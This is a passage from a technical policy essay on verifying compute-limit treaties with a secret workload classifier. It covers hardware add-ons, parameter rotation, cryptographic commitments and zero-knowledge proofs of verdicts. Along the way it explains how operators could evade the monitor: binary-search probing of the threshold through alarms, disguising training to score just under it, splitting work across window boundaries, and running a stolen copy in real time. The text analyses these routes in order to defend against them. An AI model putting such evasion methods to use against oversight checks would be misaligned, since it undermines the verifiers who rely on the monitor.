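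Tracing has other weaknesses. Two holders who compare their copies can find the differences and remove them. Whoever issues the copies could leak one and frame its holder. The fitting team, which is the most dangerous source of a leak, works on the master version, so marks on the copies can't show which member of that team leaked it. Individually marked copies are most useful for tracing leaks from the machines that run the classifier in different places.

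### What alarms reveal

An operator can learn about the classifier without stealing anything, because every verdict it hears about gives it some information. Each verdict is either an alarm or an all-clear, so it can convey at most one bit, which is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities.

Suppose the agency stores the toy classifier's threshold as a 12-bit number, which allows 2^12 = 4,096 values between 0 and 1. The operator knows the weights, so it can calculate its workloads' scores, but it doesn't know that the threshold is 0.60. It runs a workload that scores 0.5, uses the verdict to rule out half the range, and keeps repeating the test at the middle of the remaining range.

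| Score tried | Verdict | Threshold must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Pass | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | Alarm | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 0.625 | Alarm | 0.5 and 0.625 |
| 0.5625 | Pass | 0.5625 and 0.625 |

After 12 such answers the operator knows the threshold to within 1/4,096. It could stop after four, because by then it knows that training disguised to score 0.5625 will pass. The other eight answers would only let it raise the score to just under 0.60, which would save it little effort.

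An answer conveys a full bit only when the operator picks a workload that it thinks is as likely as not to trigger an alarm. If it runs ordinary inference and expects an alarm 3 percent of the time, each answer conveys at most about 0.19 bits, so learning 12 bits would take at least 62 answers. Noise in the measurements slows the search further.

The rest of the classifier is much harder to work out this way. If each of 400 trees had 100 branching points, and each point took about 17 bits to describe, the forest would contain roughly 700,000 bits. No operator could extract all of that from alarms, but an operator needs only one disguise that works.

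A covert adversary can probe the classifier with permitted work, which makes setting off alarms less risky. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows small training runs, so an operator could start one, see whether the alarm goes off, and truthfully explain the run if asked. If the operator received a verdict on every 30-second window, it could collect 12 verdicts in six minutes.

### Delaying and batching the results

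The obvious defence is to release fewer answers. If the agency reports only once a week whether anything set off an alarm, it reveals at most one bit a week, so the 12-bit search takes at least 12 weeks.

The agency's weekly statement should give the batched result as a plain yes or no, because a count of alarms could reveal the classifier's threshold. A chip produces 20,160 half-minute windows a week, so a count could convey more than 14 bits of information. An operator could spend the week running workloads whose scores rise evenly from 0 to 1. If the agency then reported alarms in 40 percent of the windows, the operator would know that the threshold was about 0.60.

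Delaying each answer slows down an operator that needs the result of one test to choose the next, though it doesn't reduce the information in the answer. With a three-month delay, 12 tests in sequence take three years, by which time the agency may have replaced the parameters. But the operator could instead try many scores at once, so a delay without batching gives little protection.

The agency cannot hide some verdicts, because operators see whether inspectors arrive. It can make these verdicts harder to infer by also inspecting at random. Suppose each round has a 50% chance of an alarm, and the agency inspects after every alarm and after half of the all-clears. Whether inspectors arrive then reveals only about 0.31 bits per round, so learning 12 bits takes at least 39 rounds. The drawback is that the agency inspects many operators who have done nothing to cause an alarm.

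All of this is hard on an accused state, which will want to see which windows set off the alarm, what they scored and why. In its 2025 reply, Iran complained repeatedly that the IAEA had made claims without supplying documents, and had raised some of them for the first time in a report to the agency's board. A secret classifier would let every accused state make the same complaint, including innocent ones.

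But the evidence can reveal the parameters. In the toy example, undisguised training scores 0.83, and the same training with its traffic cut from 0.7 to 0.1 scores 0.71. An operator who sees both scores can divide the 0.12 drop in score by the 0.6 drop in traffic and find that the weight on traffic is 0.2. Two more comparisons would reveal the other weights.

The agency could show the accused state the raw telemetry from the suspect windows but keep the scores secret. It could also treat an alarm only as a reason to send inspectors, and base any accusation on what they find. That is probably the best compromise for a single agency, and disclosing the parameters later would let the state check the original alarm. But if a falsely accused state had to keep its chips off in the meantime, a three-month delay could mean losing three months of a data centre's work before it learned why.

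## Secret checks inside chips and regular replacement: the flexHEG proposal

If states won't let telemetry leave the country, the classifier has to run in the operator's own data centre. The most detailed plan for such a check is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a proposed add-on to AI chips that would monitor what the chips do. ARIA, a British research agency, commissioned three linked reports on flexHEG. The reports, which appeared in April 2025, also describe how rival states could jointly approve changes to the checks.

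### A sealed processor beside each chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes two added parts. A small guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre and can read the data and instructions going in and out of the AI chip. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both chips. If anyone tries to open it, sensors trigger a wipe of the secrets inside, including the private key the processor uses to sign its reports. The enclosure could also destroy the AI chip.

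The guarantee processor could either report whether a chip has complied with the treaty or stop the chip from violating it. Secret parameters fit the reporting version better. If a chip locks up when it detects training, its operator sees the result immediately and can easily probe for the threshold. A processor that only reports can encrypt its results and send them in weekly batches.

The designers want the hardware and code to be open source so that every state can look for backdoors, which conflicts with keeping the classifier secret. Petrie and Aarne think secrecy would make it much harder for a covert adversary to imitate permitted work without risking detection. But they think the logic would be hard to keep from states, and that secrecy wouldn't work at all in agreements that depend on an open mechanism. A partial solution is to publish all the code and keep only the parameter file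 it loads secret. States could then check that the processor has no hidden way to spy on them, but they couldn't tell from the code which workloads raise an alarm.

Nobody could install this soon. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) graded 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and put on-chip metering, including flexHEG, in the second-lowest of four grades, which covers plausible ideas without working prototypes, though Petrie and Aarne do mention one prototype that measures power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG parts would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips from the most advanced AI development after a manufacturer starts work. Adding the parts to existing chips might take two to four years if it went smoothly.

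### How a new version gets approved

The processors have to accept updates so that the parameters can be replaced, but they have to reject updates from one state acting alone. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure, n parties each hold a signing key, and a processor accepts a new version only if at least k of them have signed it. For example, an update might need signatures from at least five of seven states.

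1. Engineers finish the new version and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. Each state that approves signs the hash with its private key.
3. The operator loads the file and the signatures onto the processor.
4. The processor computes the hash for itself and checks each signature against it. It ignores signers who aren't on its list and counts each of the others only once.
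5. At five valid signatures it accepts the new version. With four, it keeps the old one.

Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring signatures from a supermajority for changes to the whole system and from a smaller majority for changes to a parameter file within a specified range. The stricter requirement for system changes makes sense because they can alter who signs later updates and how many signatures those updates need. In both cases, signers approve a complete file, whereas threshold sharing splits the secret itself.

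Signing an update doesn't ensure that operators install it. A chip could require a new licence periodically, with each licence specifying the oldest version it allows. An operator could then delay an update only until its licence expires, so a three-month licence would allow a delay of up to three months. If the processor only reports, updates don't need to be forced, because each report identifies the version that produced it and the verifier can reject reports from old versions.

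### Vetoes, expiry dates and the fallback

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) starts from a stricter rule for states. A few major states or blocs would act as approvers, and all of them would have to sign each new version. Voting would be quicker, but a majority could pass rules aimed at one country's chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to hold out for enough votes to block a change, which would be three if an update needs five votes out of seven.

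Each version would also have a limited lifetime, such as three months, after which the chip locks. This would make everyone update, but it would also let one approver paralyse the system by refusing to sign the next version. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers, perhaps a majority or even just one, extend the life of the current version.

That safeguard could help a state that has stolen the current parameters and wants them to stay in force. Under consensus, it can veto the replacement, and if one signature is enough for an extension, it can provide that too. Aarne and Petrie also warn that an approver could sign a new version in public, secretly sign an extension of the old one, and keep running the old one in some of its data centres. They suggest keeping each signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and can't approve two conflicting versions,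 though they leave the details to further research. A treaty could also make it easier to replace parameters than to extend them, say by requiring four signatures for a replacement and six for an extension. Chips would then lock only if neither received enough signatures.

Instead of locking, an expired chip could revert to a baseline ruleset, a permanent fallback that allows only limited uses. It might allow any computing in clusters too small to be dangerous, plus workloads the authorities have already approved, such as inference on a given model. This would suit a treaty that permits inference, because a dispute over parameters wouldn't shut down services people use. But the fallback shouldn't contain a secret classifier, because the fallback is permanent and nobody could reliably replace the classifier after a leak. Nobody could reliably fix bugs in the fallback either, and Aarne and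 Petrie think the fallback would be very hard to build into early versions.

### Signing parameters without reading them

A state can read code before it signs, and it will want to read secret parameters too, in case they let a rival's training pass or flag its own inference. But if seven states read the parameters, all seven will know how to beat the classifier that monitors them. States can sign without reading the file, because a signature covers only the hash. The main difficulty is giving them a good reason to do so.

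States could sign only a permitted range and leave the exact values to an agency. In the toy classifier, they might agree that the threshold must lie between 0.55 and 0.65, and the processor would reject any file outside those limits. But an operator who knows the range and the weights can adjust a workload to score below the whole range. Training with irregular timing scored 0.58 at a rhythm of 0.40. At a rhythm of 0.33 it scores just under 0.55 and passes wherever the agency sets the threshold. A wider range reveals less about the threshold but gives the agency more room for rigging, since it could set 0.65 for a friend and 0.55 for a rival. Trees have no obvious range, so for them states could agree on limits to the classifier's behaviour, such as a maximum rate of false alarms on an agreed set of recordings.

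They could also delegate the job entirely, by authorising an agency's key to sign parameter files and nothing else. Only the agency's engineers would then see the parameters. The agency could leak them in any of the ways inspectorates have leaked secrets before, but it couldn't change the code or the list of signers. This would make rigging harder than it would be with a sole custodian, but would barely reduce the risk of leaks.

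The most interesting option lets each state test the classifier without seeing it. Petrie and colleagues describe evaluations in which a guarantee processor runs a secret test on a secret AI model and reveals only the result to the tester and the model's developer. A prototype built on confidential computing already exists. If the classifier took the model's place, a state could test it on the state's own recordings of training and inference, learn how it did, and then sign the hash of the exact classifier file it tested.

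But a state with unlimited tests could keep trying ways to disguise its workloads until one fooled the classifier, as a thief could with a stolen copy, so the tests need to be limited. For example, each state might submit 1,000 recordings once per version and learn only whether the classifier got at least 95 percent of them right, which reveals at most one bit. This test should expose a classifier that is plainly bad or biased, but not a backdoor that responds to a pattern only its maker knows.

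A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might do some of this without a sealed machine. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the American think tank IFP, says such methods remain "egregiously expensive" for AI. But that judgement is about AI workloads. The classifier is a forest of 400 trees, which is tiny next to a large model, so proofs about the classifier alone may be practical.

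These options combine well. An agency could write the parameters, the states could sign the limits, and each state could get one test per version.

### One opened box is enough

Whatever the states decide, running the classifier on flexHEG devices puts a copy of the secret beside every monitored chip, in a building the operator controls. Good enclosures exist for smaller devices, but Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best now available. They count four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the US standard for physical protection. Nobody has publicly broken these, although researchers broke an older IBM device.

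If every device holds the same parameter file, an operator has to open only one enclosure to read it, whereas escaping an enforced limit on training would require opening thousands. The operator could then report the opened device as broken, which would be plausible because hardware often fails during large training runs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, the run suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones.

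Spot checks are poor at finding a single opened device. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one in 1,000 finished devices would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. At the same sampling rate, the chance of catching a single compromised device is 0.1 percent.

Ansari argues that such hardware should aim to make tampering evident, much as IAEA verification does, rather than impossible. Evidence of tampering can't make leaked parameters secret again, but it lets the verifier detect the leak and replace them. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that rival blocs build the enclosures for each other's chips, which would give each bloc a strong motive to build them well. The safest course is probably to keep the classifier off the chips. The guarantee processors would only record and sign telemetry, and the classifier would run on a few heavily guarded machines.

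### How much rotation helps

Since nobody can rule out a leak, a verifier can try to limit how long each one stays useful, by rotating the parameters. Suppose they leak at a constant hazard λ, which is roughly the chance of a leak in any month while they are still secret. The verifier replaces them every T months, and each new version starts out secret. By t months after its release, a version has leaked with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Averaging this from 0 to T gives the expected share of time during which the operator knows the parameters in force:

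exposed share = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT).

If 60 people each have a 1 percent chance of leaking in a year, the hazard λ is about 5 percent a month. These figures are invented for illustration. With yearly rotation, λT is 0.6 and e^(−0.6) is 0.549, so the exposed share is 1 − 0.451/0.6, or about 25 percent. With monthly rotation, λT is 0.05 and the share is about 2.5 percent.

The last column below uses the earlier detection rates of 95 percent for secret parameters and 6 percent after an unnoticed theft.

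| Rotation | Exposed share | Expected detection |
|---|---|---|
| Every ten years | 83% | 21% |
| Yearly | 25% | 73% |
| Quarterly | 7% | 89% |
| Monthly | 2.5% | 93% |
| Weekly | 0.6% | 94% |

Most of the gain in detection comes from shortening the rotation interval to a few months. Going from monthly to weekly rotation requires more than four times as many refits and raises detection by about one or two percentage points.

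The exposed share depends only on the product of λ and T, so a verifier can reduce it by lowering either. If only five people had access, yearly rotation would give the same 2.5 percent as monthly rotation with 60. But if chips carry three-month licences, an operator can turn monthly rotation into quarterly rotation by updating as late as allowed, which raises the exposed share to 7 percent.

Rotation makes each leak less valuable but no less likely. At a leak rate of 5 percent a month, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 45 percent however often the verifier rotates. The table may understate the benefit of rotation, because large training runs last for months. A three-month run spans at least three monthly versions. If the thefts are independent, the chance that three versions in a row all leak while in force is about one in 8,600.

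### Where the formula fails

They may well not be independent. A spy on the fitting team can copy every version as it appears, so no version ever starts out secret. If the spy needs a week to deliver each copy, monthly rotation leaves the parameters exposed about 77 percent of the time. Even a modest chance of such a spy accounts for most of the expected exposure. If the chance is 10 percent, and we count the parameters as always exposed when the spy exists, the expected exposed share under monthly rotation rises from 2.5 percent to about 12 percent, and faster rotation can't bring it below 10 percent.

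The formula also fails if the new parameters resemble the old ones. Suppose an operator has stolen the toy classifier and disguises its training to score 0.58. If the verifier changes the weights from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, the disguised training scores 0.57 and still passes. Weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20 would raise its score to 0.64, and the classifier would flag it. But the verifier can't choose weights freely, because the classifier still has to distinguish training from inference. Refitting a forest on the same recordings with different random choices would produce 400 new trees but probably nearly the same verdicts.

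The disguises in Rahman and Tajdari's white-box round show what a useful rotation has to change. In one, the evader ran its copy of the classifier in real time and trained only while the estimated probability of training stayed below 0.30. New trees could defeat this disguise because the evader's copy would no longer match. In another, the evader placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that training filled less than half of each. This could work against any set of trees if the window boundaries stay the same. A verifier should therefore also vary the window boundaries and features, and fit the classifier on new disguises. Somebody has to invent those disguises and check each version for false alarms, which may be the main limit on how often the classifier can be rotated.

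### Reading old logs with a new classifier

Petrie and Aarne also suggest running each new version over old usage logs to look for breaches that earlier versions missed. This avoids much of the leak problem, because an operator cheating today can't have a stolen copy of a classifier that engineers will fit next year. Even a permanent insider is little help. By the time the insider can warn the operator about the new classifier, the telemetry is already logged and the operator can't disguise it better.

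The best available evidence on how well this would work comes from the white-box round, where Rahman and Tajdari's refitted classifier caught disguises 43 to 87 percent of the time. A later classifier might well catch a disguise that got past the stolen version 94 percent of the time. Three re-readings, each with an independent 43 percent chance, would catch it 81 percent of the time, but the real figure would be lower because successive classifiers probably share blind spots. The refitted classifier had also learned from other disguises of the same round, so a verifier that doesn't invent new disguises to train on shouldn't expect to catch as many.

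Re-reading works by deterrence, since it may expose a training run a year later, when the model already exists. A covert adversary has to worry about every classifier that anyone will ever fit, but a state that expects to be far ahead within the year may not care. Re-reading could also produce false accusations, since a verifier that tries enough classifiers on a rival's logs will eventually find one that raises an alarm. The treaty would therefore have to fix in advance how many re-readings it allows.

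The logs must be kept for as long as the verifier wants to re-read them. With quarterly rotation, keeping them for three years would expose each day's work to about 12 later versions. The storage needed depends heavily on the kind of record. The estimates below allow four bytes for each of the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari use and two bytes for each sample from Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe. The middle row uses Petrie and Aarne's rough figure for a log of the operations sent to a chip.

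| Record | One chip, one year | 100,000 chips, three years |
|---|---|---|
| Nine readings, once a second | 1.1 gigabytes | 340 terabytes |
| Log of operations | 315 gigabytes | 95 petabytes |
| Current, ten million samples a second | 631 terabytes | 189 exabytes |

The slow readings would fit on fewer than twenty large hard disks, but storing all the raw current data from every chip is infeasible. A later classifier can only detect what the logs still contain. Gargiulo and Kulp's rule for spotting the brief power dip of an optimizer update needs fast samples, so a verifier that had kept only summary features couldn't apply it to last year's workloads. A compromise would be to keep all the slow readings, plus the raw current for five randomly chosen seconds a day per chip, which comes to about 11 petabytes.

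Petrie and Aarne want guarantee processors to hold months of logs in their own memory. Years of logs would have to go on ordinary disks, with hashes in the processor's secure memory to reveal any later change. The verifier could send random challenges to check that the operator still has the records. If the logs stay on the operator's premises, each new classifier has to run there, and its secret parameters may leak. Storing copies at the agency would avoid that risk, if states allowed it.

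The treaty would also need a rule for missing logs. Chips and disks often fail in large data centres, so some gaps will be innocent, but an operator that faces no penalty for gaps will tend to delete records that incriminate it.

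## Committing to the parameters now and disclosing them later: cryptographic escrow

Once a version of the classifier is no longer in use, the agency can publish it so that every state can check the old verdicts. But the check means little if the agency could have changed the parameters in the meantime. The agency could rule that out by publishing a commitment to the parameters before using them. Arms control researchers have designed several systems around commitments.

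### Sealed declarations in arms control

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes a way to break a deadlock over North Korea. The United States wants a complete list of the country's nuclear sites at the outset, and North Korea fears that the Americans would use the list to choose bombing targets if talks collapsed. North Korea would write the whole declaration at the start but publish only a commitment to it, short enough to fit on a piece of paper. It would then open the entry for each site, one at a time, before inspectors visit that site.

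The design also deals with sites that North Korea leaves out. North Korea commits to an entry for every point on a grid of 151,200 points, about a mile apart, that covers the country, although only 100 to 200 sites probably exist. If the United States sees something suspicious at a point, North Korea opens that entry and keeps the others sealed. The opened entry shows either a declared site or a claim that nothing is there, which inspectors can go and test.

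Garwin (1990) had already proposed a version of this idea in *Verification of Limits on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE)*. Every battalion would send the other side an encrypted list of its tanks, aircraft and other limited equipment each day. When inspectors chose a battalion, its government would hand over the readable list and the key. The inspectors would encrypt the list again and check that the result matched the file they already had. Garwin also suggested deleting every other character of the encrypted file, so that a stolen key couldn't recover the list but enough would remain for the check.

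Garwin's inspectors wouldn't have to count everything either. If a tenth of a battalion's equipment were missing from its list, inspectors who checked 23 pieces of equipment at random would find at least one unlisted item 91 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^23 = 0.91).

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) applies commitments to individual warheads. Whenever a warhead moves or goes in for repair, its owner sends the other side a commitment to a record of the event. Each record contains the commitment to the previous record, so nobody can rewrite the warhead's history undetected. At agreed intervals, the other side can ask to see particular fields, such as the location. The project team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

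In all of these proposals the inspected state holds the secret, but with a workload classifier the inspecting agency does. The commitment therefore protects states from the agency.

### Hashes, nonces and hash trees

To commit to a classifier, the agency picks a long random number, called a nonce, and publishes

C = H(parameters, nonce).

H is a hash function, and C is the fingerprint it produces. The agency opens the commitment by publishing the parameters and the nonce, which let anyone recompute C. The commitment is hiding if C reveals nothing useful about the parameters. It is binding if the agency can't find different parameters that give the same C. With a sound 256-bit hash function, finding any two files with the same fingerprint takes about 2^128 attempts.

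The nonce protects guessable secrets. Suppose everyone knows that the toy classifier's three weights are multiples of 0.05 adding up to 1, and that its threshold is a whole number of hundredths. That leaves 231 × 101 = 23,331 possible classifiers. Without a nonce, an operator could hash them all in about a second and see which one matches C. A 256-bit nonce prevents this because the operator would have to guess the nonce as well.

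If an operator has stolen last quarter's forest and the agency has changed only its 12-bit threshold, the operator has 4,096 possibilities to try, whereas a forest of 400 trees is far too big to guess from scratch. Without a nonce in the commitment, the operator could hash each possibility and compare the result with C. A thief could use the same test to check whether a stolen copy is genuine. The agency should therefore keep the nonce off the machines that run the classifier, which don't need it.

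A hash tree lets the agency open one part of the secret alone. Suppose the agency divides the toy classifier into its weights, its threshold, the definitions of its features, and the rule for how many alarms count as a detection. It hashes each part with a separate nonce to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It then combines them in pairs:

h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), C = H(h12, h34).

It can open only the threshold by publishing 0.60, that part's nonce, h1 and h34. Anyone can then compute h2, h12 and C, in that order, without learning anything about the weights. Each part needs its own nonce because a threshold alone is easy to guess. A forest of 400 trees needs nine levels of hashing, since 2^9 = 512, so opening one tree takes nine extra fingerprints, or 288 bytes.

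Rival governments may not trust each other's hash functions. Perry and Zhukov therefore hash everything with both an American and a Russian standard and put the two fingerprints side by side. A cheat could swap the secret only by finding a second file that matches both fingerprints, so binding holds if either function is sound. Hiding requires both to be sound, since either fingerprint might leak information about the secret. Philippe and colleagues point to more elaborate combinations that keep each property as long as one of the functions has it.

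### The toy classifier in escrow

One quarter of monitoring might go like this:

1. Before the quarter starts, the member states send the agency a fresh random number. The agency publishes one commitment to the classifier's code, the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the threshold 0.60, a nonce and the states' number. Philippe and colleagues include an outside number like this to prove that nobody made the commitment earlier.
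2. Devices in the data centres sign their telemetry. The agency stores it and publishes a fingerprint of each day's records.
3. The agency runs the classifier and commits each day to all its verdicts, passes as well as alarms.
4. One state's workload scores 0.63. The agency reports an alarm and sends inspectors.
5. At the end of the quarter, the agency retires these parameters and brings in new ones.
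6. The agency opens the commitment. Every party checks that the file and nonce give C, runs the classifier on the stored telemetry, and gets 0.63.

The re-run has to reproduce each verdict exactly. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that this is difficult for language models because chips usually do approximate arithmetic, and the result can change with the order in which they add numbers. In a forest, a tiny difference in one feature could send a window of telemetry down a different branch. The agency can avoid this by using whole-number arithmetic throughout and committing to the exact code.

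The protocol stops the agency from changing the test to fit an accusation, because once the agency has published C, only the original weights match it. Under those weights, a workload with rhythm 0.4, dips 0.8 and traffic 0.7 scores 0.58 and passes. If the agency could later claim that the weights had been 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the same workload would score 0.62 and the agency could accuse its operator. It could also clear the state that scored 0.63 by claiming weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which would lower that score to 0.58. Neither claim would look suspicious, since both sets of weights still flag undisguised training and pass ordinary inference.

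The treaty should allow only one commitment per version of the parameters, because an agency with fifty on file could open whichever one suited it. It also needs a rule for when the agency refuses to open a commitment, or can't because it has lost the nonce. Cancelling the alarms that relied on those parameters would let the agency protect a violator by losing the nonce, but upholding them would force states to accept accusations that nobody can check. The agency could give pieces of the nonce to several parties in advance, so that it no longer decides whether the commitment can be opened.

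### Bad parameters, earlier leaks and ignored alarms

A commitment fixes bad parameters as firmly as good ones. If the agency set the threshold at 0.85 for one country's data centres, disclosure would reveal this, but by then the country might have finished its training run. A well-hidden backdoor might go unnoticed even after disclosure.

The agency could make rigging harder by also committing to the recordings and the program it uses to fit the forest. Outsiders would then draw the program's random seed, so that the agency couldn't fit a thousand forests and keep one that favoured a friend. After disclosure, anyone with access to the recordings could repeat the fitting and compare the result with the disclosed parameters.

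A commitment also can't show who has seen the parameters. If a spy copied the file before the quarter began, the agency can still open the commitment correctly. But disclosure gives states a new way to look for leaks, because they can then calculate scores for past workloads. Suppose honest operators have about 1 percent of their windows between 0.55 and 0.60, and one operator has 20 percent there (both percentages are invented). That operator would look suspicious. A thief who expects disclosure can aim for lower scores, but would probably have to train more slowly.

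The agency might also ignore some of its alarms. Re-running the classifier would reveal this if states could see each other's telemetry, but they may well refuse to share it, since power records show how busy a data centre is and perhaps what it is doing. Each state could then check only the verdicts on its own chips, where it has the least reason to suspect the agency of being too lenient.

### How long to wait before disclosure

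A short delay helps an accused state but makes the next version of the classifier easier to evade. If the agency publishes each version as soon as it retires it, every operator gets the old parameters, even in states with no spies. A thief would have the same information after the verifier noticed the theft and refitted the classifier. In Rahman and Tajdari's results, detection in that case was 43 to 87 percent, compared with about 95 percent with a secret classifier, though the theft may not explain the whole drop.

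With quarterly versions and a one-year delay before disclosure, operators would always be studying a classifier that the agency had replaced at least four times. As with rotation, the delay helps only if the agency fits each version on new disguises, so that successive versions really differ.

A year is far too long for a falsely accused state to wait with its chips switched off. The treaty could let it demand early disclosure, but an operator could exploit this by running permitted work that resembles training, waiting for the accusation, and demanding the parameters. The agency would then have to replace them at once, and a hostile state could repeat this every few weeks.

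The agency could instead disclose only what it needs to justify one verdict. A window of telemetry follows a single path through each decision tree. In an evenly balanced tree with 100 branching points, that path passes through about seven. Across 400 trees this comes to about 2,800 of 40,000 branching points, or 7 percent of the forest. If the agency arranges its hash tree to follow the shape of the decision trees, it can open these paths and nothing else. But these are the paths that led to the verdict, so a guilty operator would learn exactly what to change.

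### Proving a verdict without opening the classifier

Long before disclosing the parameters, the agency could give the accused state a zero-knowledge proof that the classifier it committed to produces the announced verdict when applied to the signed telemetry. The proof would keep the parameters secret, so full disclosure could wait a year or more. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) describes a general protocol of this kind, which lets the public check that secret records obey secret rules and that nobody has back-dated them.

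For the toy classifier, it helps to turn everything into whole numbers. The weights become 50, 30 and 20, the threshold becomes 60, and the accused workload's features become 5, 8 and 7. Everyone knows C and the features. The agency proves that it knows weights w1, w2 and w3, a threshold t and a nonce r such that

H(w1, w2, w3, t, r) = C, and

5w1 + 8w2 + 7w3 − 10t = d, where d is between 0 and 1,023.

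Here d is 630 − 600 = 30, which also stays secret. The limits on d matter because proof systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, as a clock wraps around at twelve. In Solberg's system the prime is 2,130,706,433. A workload that scored 0.58 would give d = −20, which wraps around to 2,130,706,413 and could pass for a large positive number. Requiring the agency to prove that d fits in ten binary digits prevents this.

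Software breaks the hash and the score down into a long list of simple equations. In many systems, the prover encodes all the values in these equations as polynomials, commits to them, and then has to give their values at random points. Two different polynomials of degree k agree at no more than k points, so a false claim fails at nearly all the points that could be drawn. Solberg draws most of these points from about 2^124 possibilities and puts the chance that a false proof passes at around 2^−103. A zero-knowledge system also mixes in random numbers so that the prover's answers reveal nothing about the secrets.

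The proof covers only what the equations state. An agency that committed to a rigged forest could still prove every verdict, and the proof does not show that the telemetry is genuine. Researchers have already attacked related schemes. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) uses decision trees to construct attacks on cryptographic certificates for models, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites an attack by Gong, Liu and Li that exploits computationally trivial weights.

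A missing proof can also reveal information. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that companies usually run a language model in approximate arithmetic but prove a whole-number version. The two sometimes disagree, so whether a proof exists can depend on hidden values. With a classifier, a missing proof would suggest that the score was very close to the threshold. The agency can avoid this by using the whole-number version for its real verdicts, which is much easier with a forest than with a language model.

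An accused state may also want to know why the classifier flagged its workload. *ExpProof* (2025) proves that an explanation of a hidden model's decision is honest. The explanation comes from trying the model on nearby inputs, 300 of them in one set of tests, and fitting a simpler model to the results. For random forests, a proof took between 2 and 8.5 minutes to produce and under half a second to check. But an honest explanation reveals part of the classifier. The best simple model of the toy classifier's score is the score formula itself, so the explanation would contain the weights.

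### What the proofs would cost

Most recent work on such proofs concerns language models, which need far more computing than a forest. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved one run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. By November 2026, Solberg could prove a 4,096-token run of a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one chip, for about 6 cents, though not in zero knowledge. Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights and works on a model with 400 billion parameters. Song puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the same text.

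Nobody seems to have published the computing requirements of cryptographic escrow for a workload classifier, but Perry and Zhukov's figures allow a rough estimate. Each of their warhead records comes with a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof that the event obeyed the treaty's rules. The proof covers about 23 million equations and takes 33 minutes to produce on a rented server. It is only 384 bytes long, and the other side can check it in under 25 milliseconds.

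For the forest, the agency would have to prove one path through each of 400 trees, and nearly all the work is hashing. Perry and Zhukov give 826,000 equations for proving one entry in a hash tree with the American standard hash function. They give 4,050 with Poseidon, a hash function that cryptographers designed for such proofs. If the time grows in proportion to the number of equations:

| Hash function | Equations for 400 trees | Time on one server |
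|---|---|---|
| American standard (SHA-256) | 330 million | About 8 hours |
| Poseidon | 1.6 million | About 2.3 minutes |

Either would be fine for a single disputed alarm. Adding the Russian standard would take even longer, so governments that insist on their own hash functions will increase the computing time.

Proving every verdict would be infeasible, because a treaty that covers 100,000 chips would produce 288 million half-minute verdicts a day. But states could ask for proofs of a random sample, as with Garwin's 23 tanks, which would help with ignored alarms. Suppose the agency records false passes for a friendly state's secret training run on 100 chips, or 0.1 percent of verdicts. A sample of 2,302 verdicts would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one false pass. With Poseidon, four servers could produce that many proofs in a day. If the proofs cover telemetry that the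 agency has also committed to, rivals could check each other's verdicts without seeing each other's telemetry.

The agency must not know in advance which verdicts the states will pick to check, or it could falsify only the others. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) solves this problem for records of training runs by having an auditor sign off the complete chain of commitments before anyone reveals the random number that selects the sample. The same order would work for verdicts.

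Sampling on this scale needs properly zero-knowledge proofs. Solberg estimates that proofs without that property would reveal a secret language model's weights after about 20,000 uses. At 2,302 proofs a day, the agency would reach that number in nine days. A forest is much smaller, so its parameters might be revealed sooner.

States would also have to agree on who sets the system up. Perry and Zhukov's method needs a one-time setup with secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Rivals could run the setup jointly, or use a system like Solberg's, which needs no secret setup but produces proofs of about 135 megabytes.

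The agency could use similar techniques to prove how it fitted the forest, without waiting for disclosure. *ZKBoost* (2026) gives a method for proving that a tree-based model, including a random forest, came from a stated training procedure. In tests on one kind of tree model with 25 to 200 trees, the method's running time rose in proportion to the number of trees.

Once the agency discloses a version, nobody needs proofs of its verdicts, because rerunning the classifier is far faster. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), proving one block of a language model took 41 seconds, and rerunning it openly took 0.09 seconds.

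## Parameters supplied by one party: US cryptographic standards and planted backdoors

A commitment shows that an agency hasn't changed its parameters, but not that it chose them honestly. Cryptographers have faced this problem for decades, because several US encryption standards contain numbers supplied by the National Security Agency (NSA), which also breaks other people's codes. One set of numbers could have given the NSA a hidden key, while another was suspected for years but turned out to be ordinary.

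### The constants in Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software needs random numbers that nobody else can predict. Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, turns a small random secret into a long stream of such numbers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made it a standard in June 2006.

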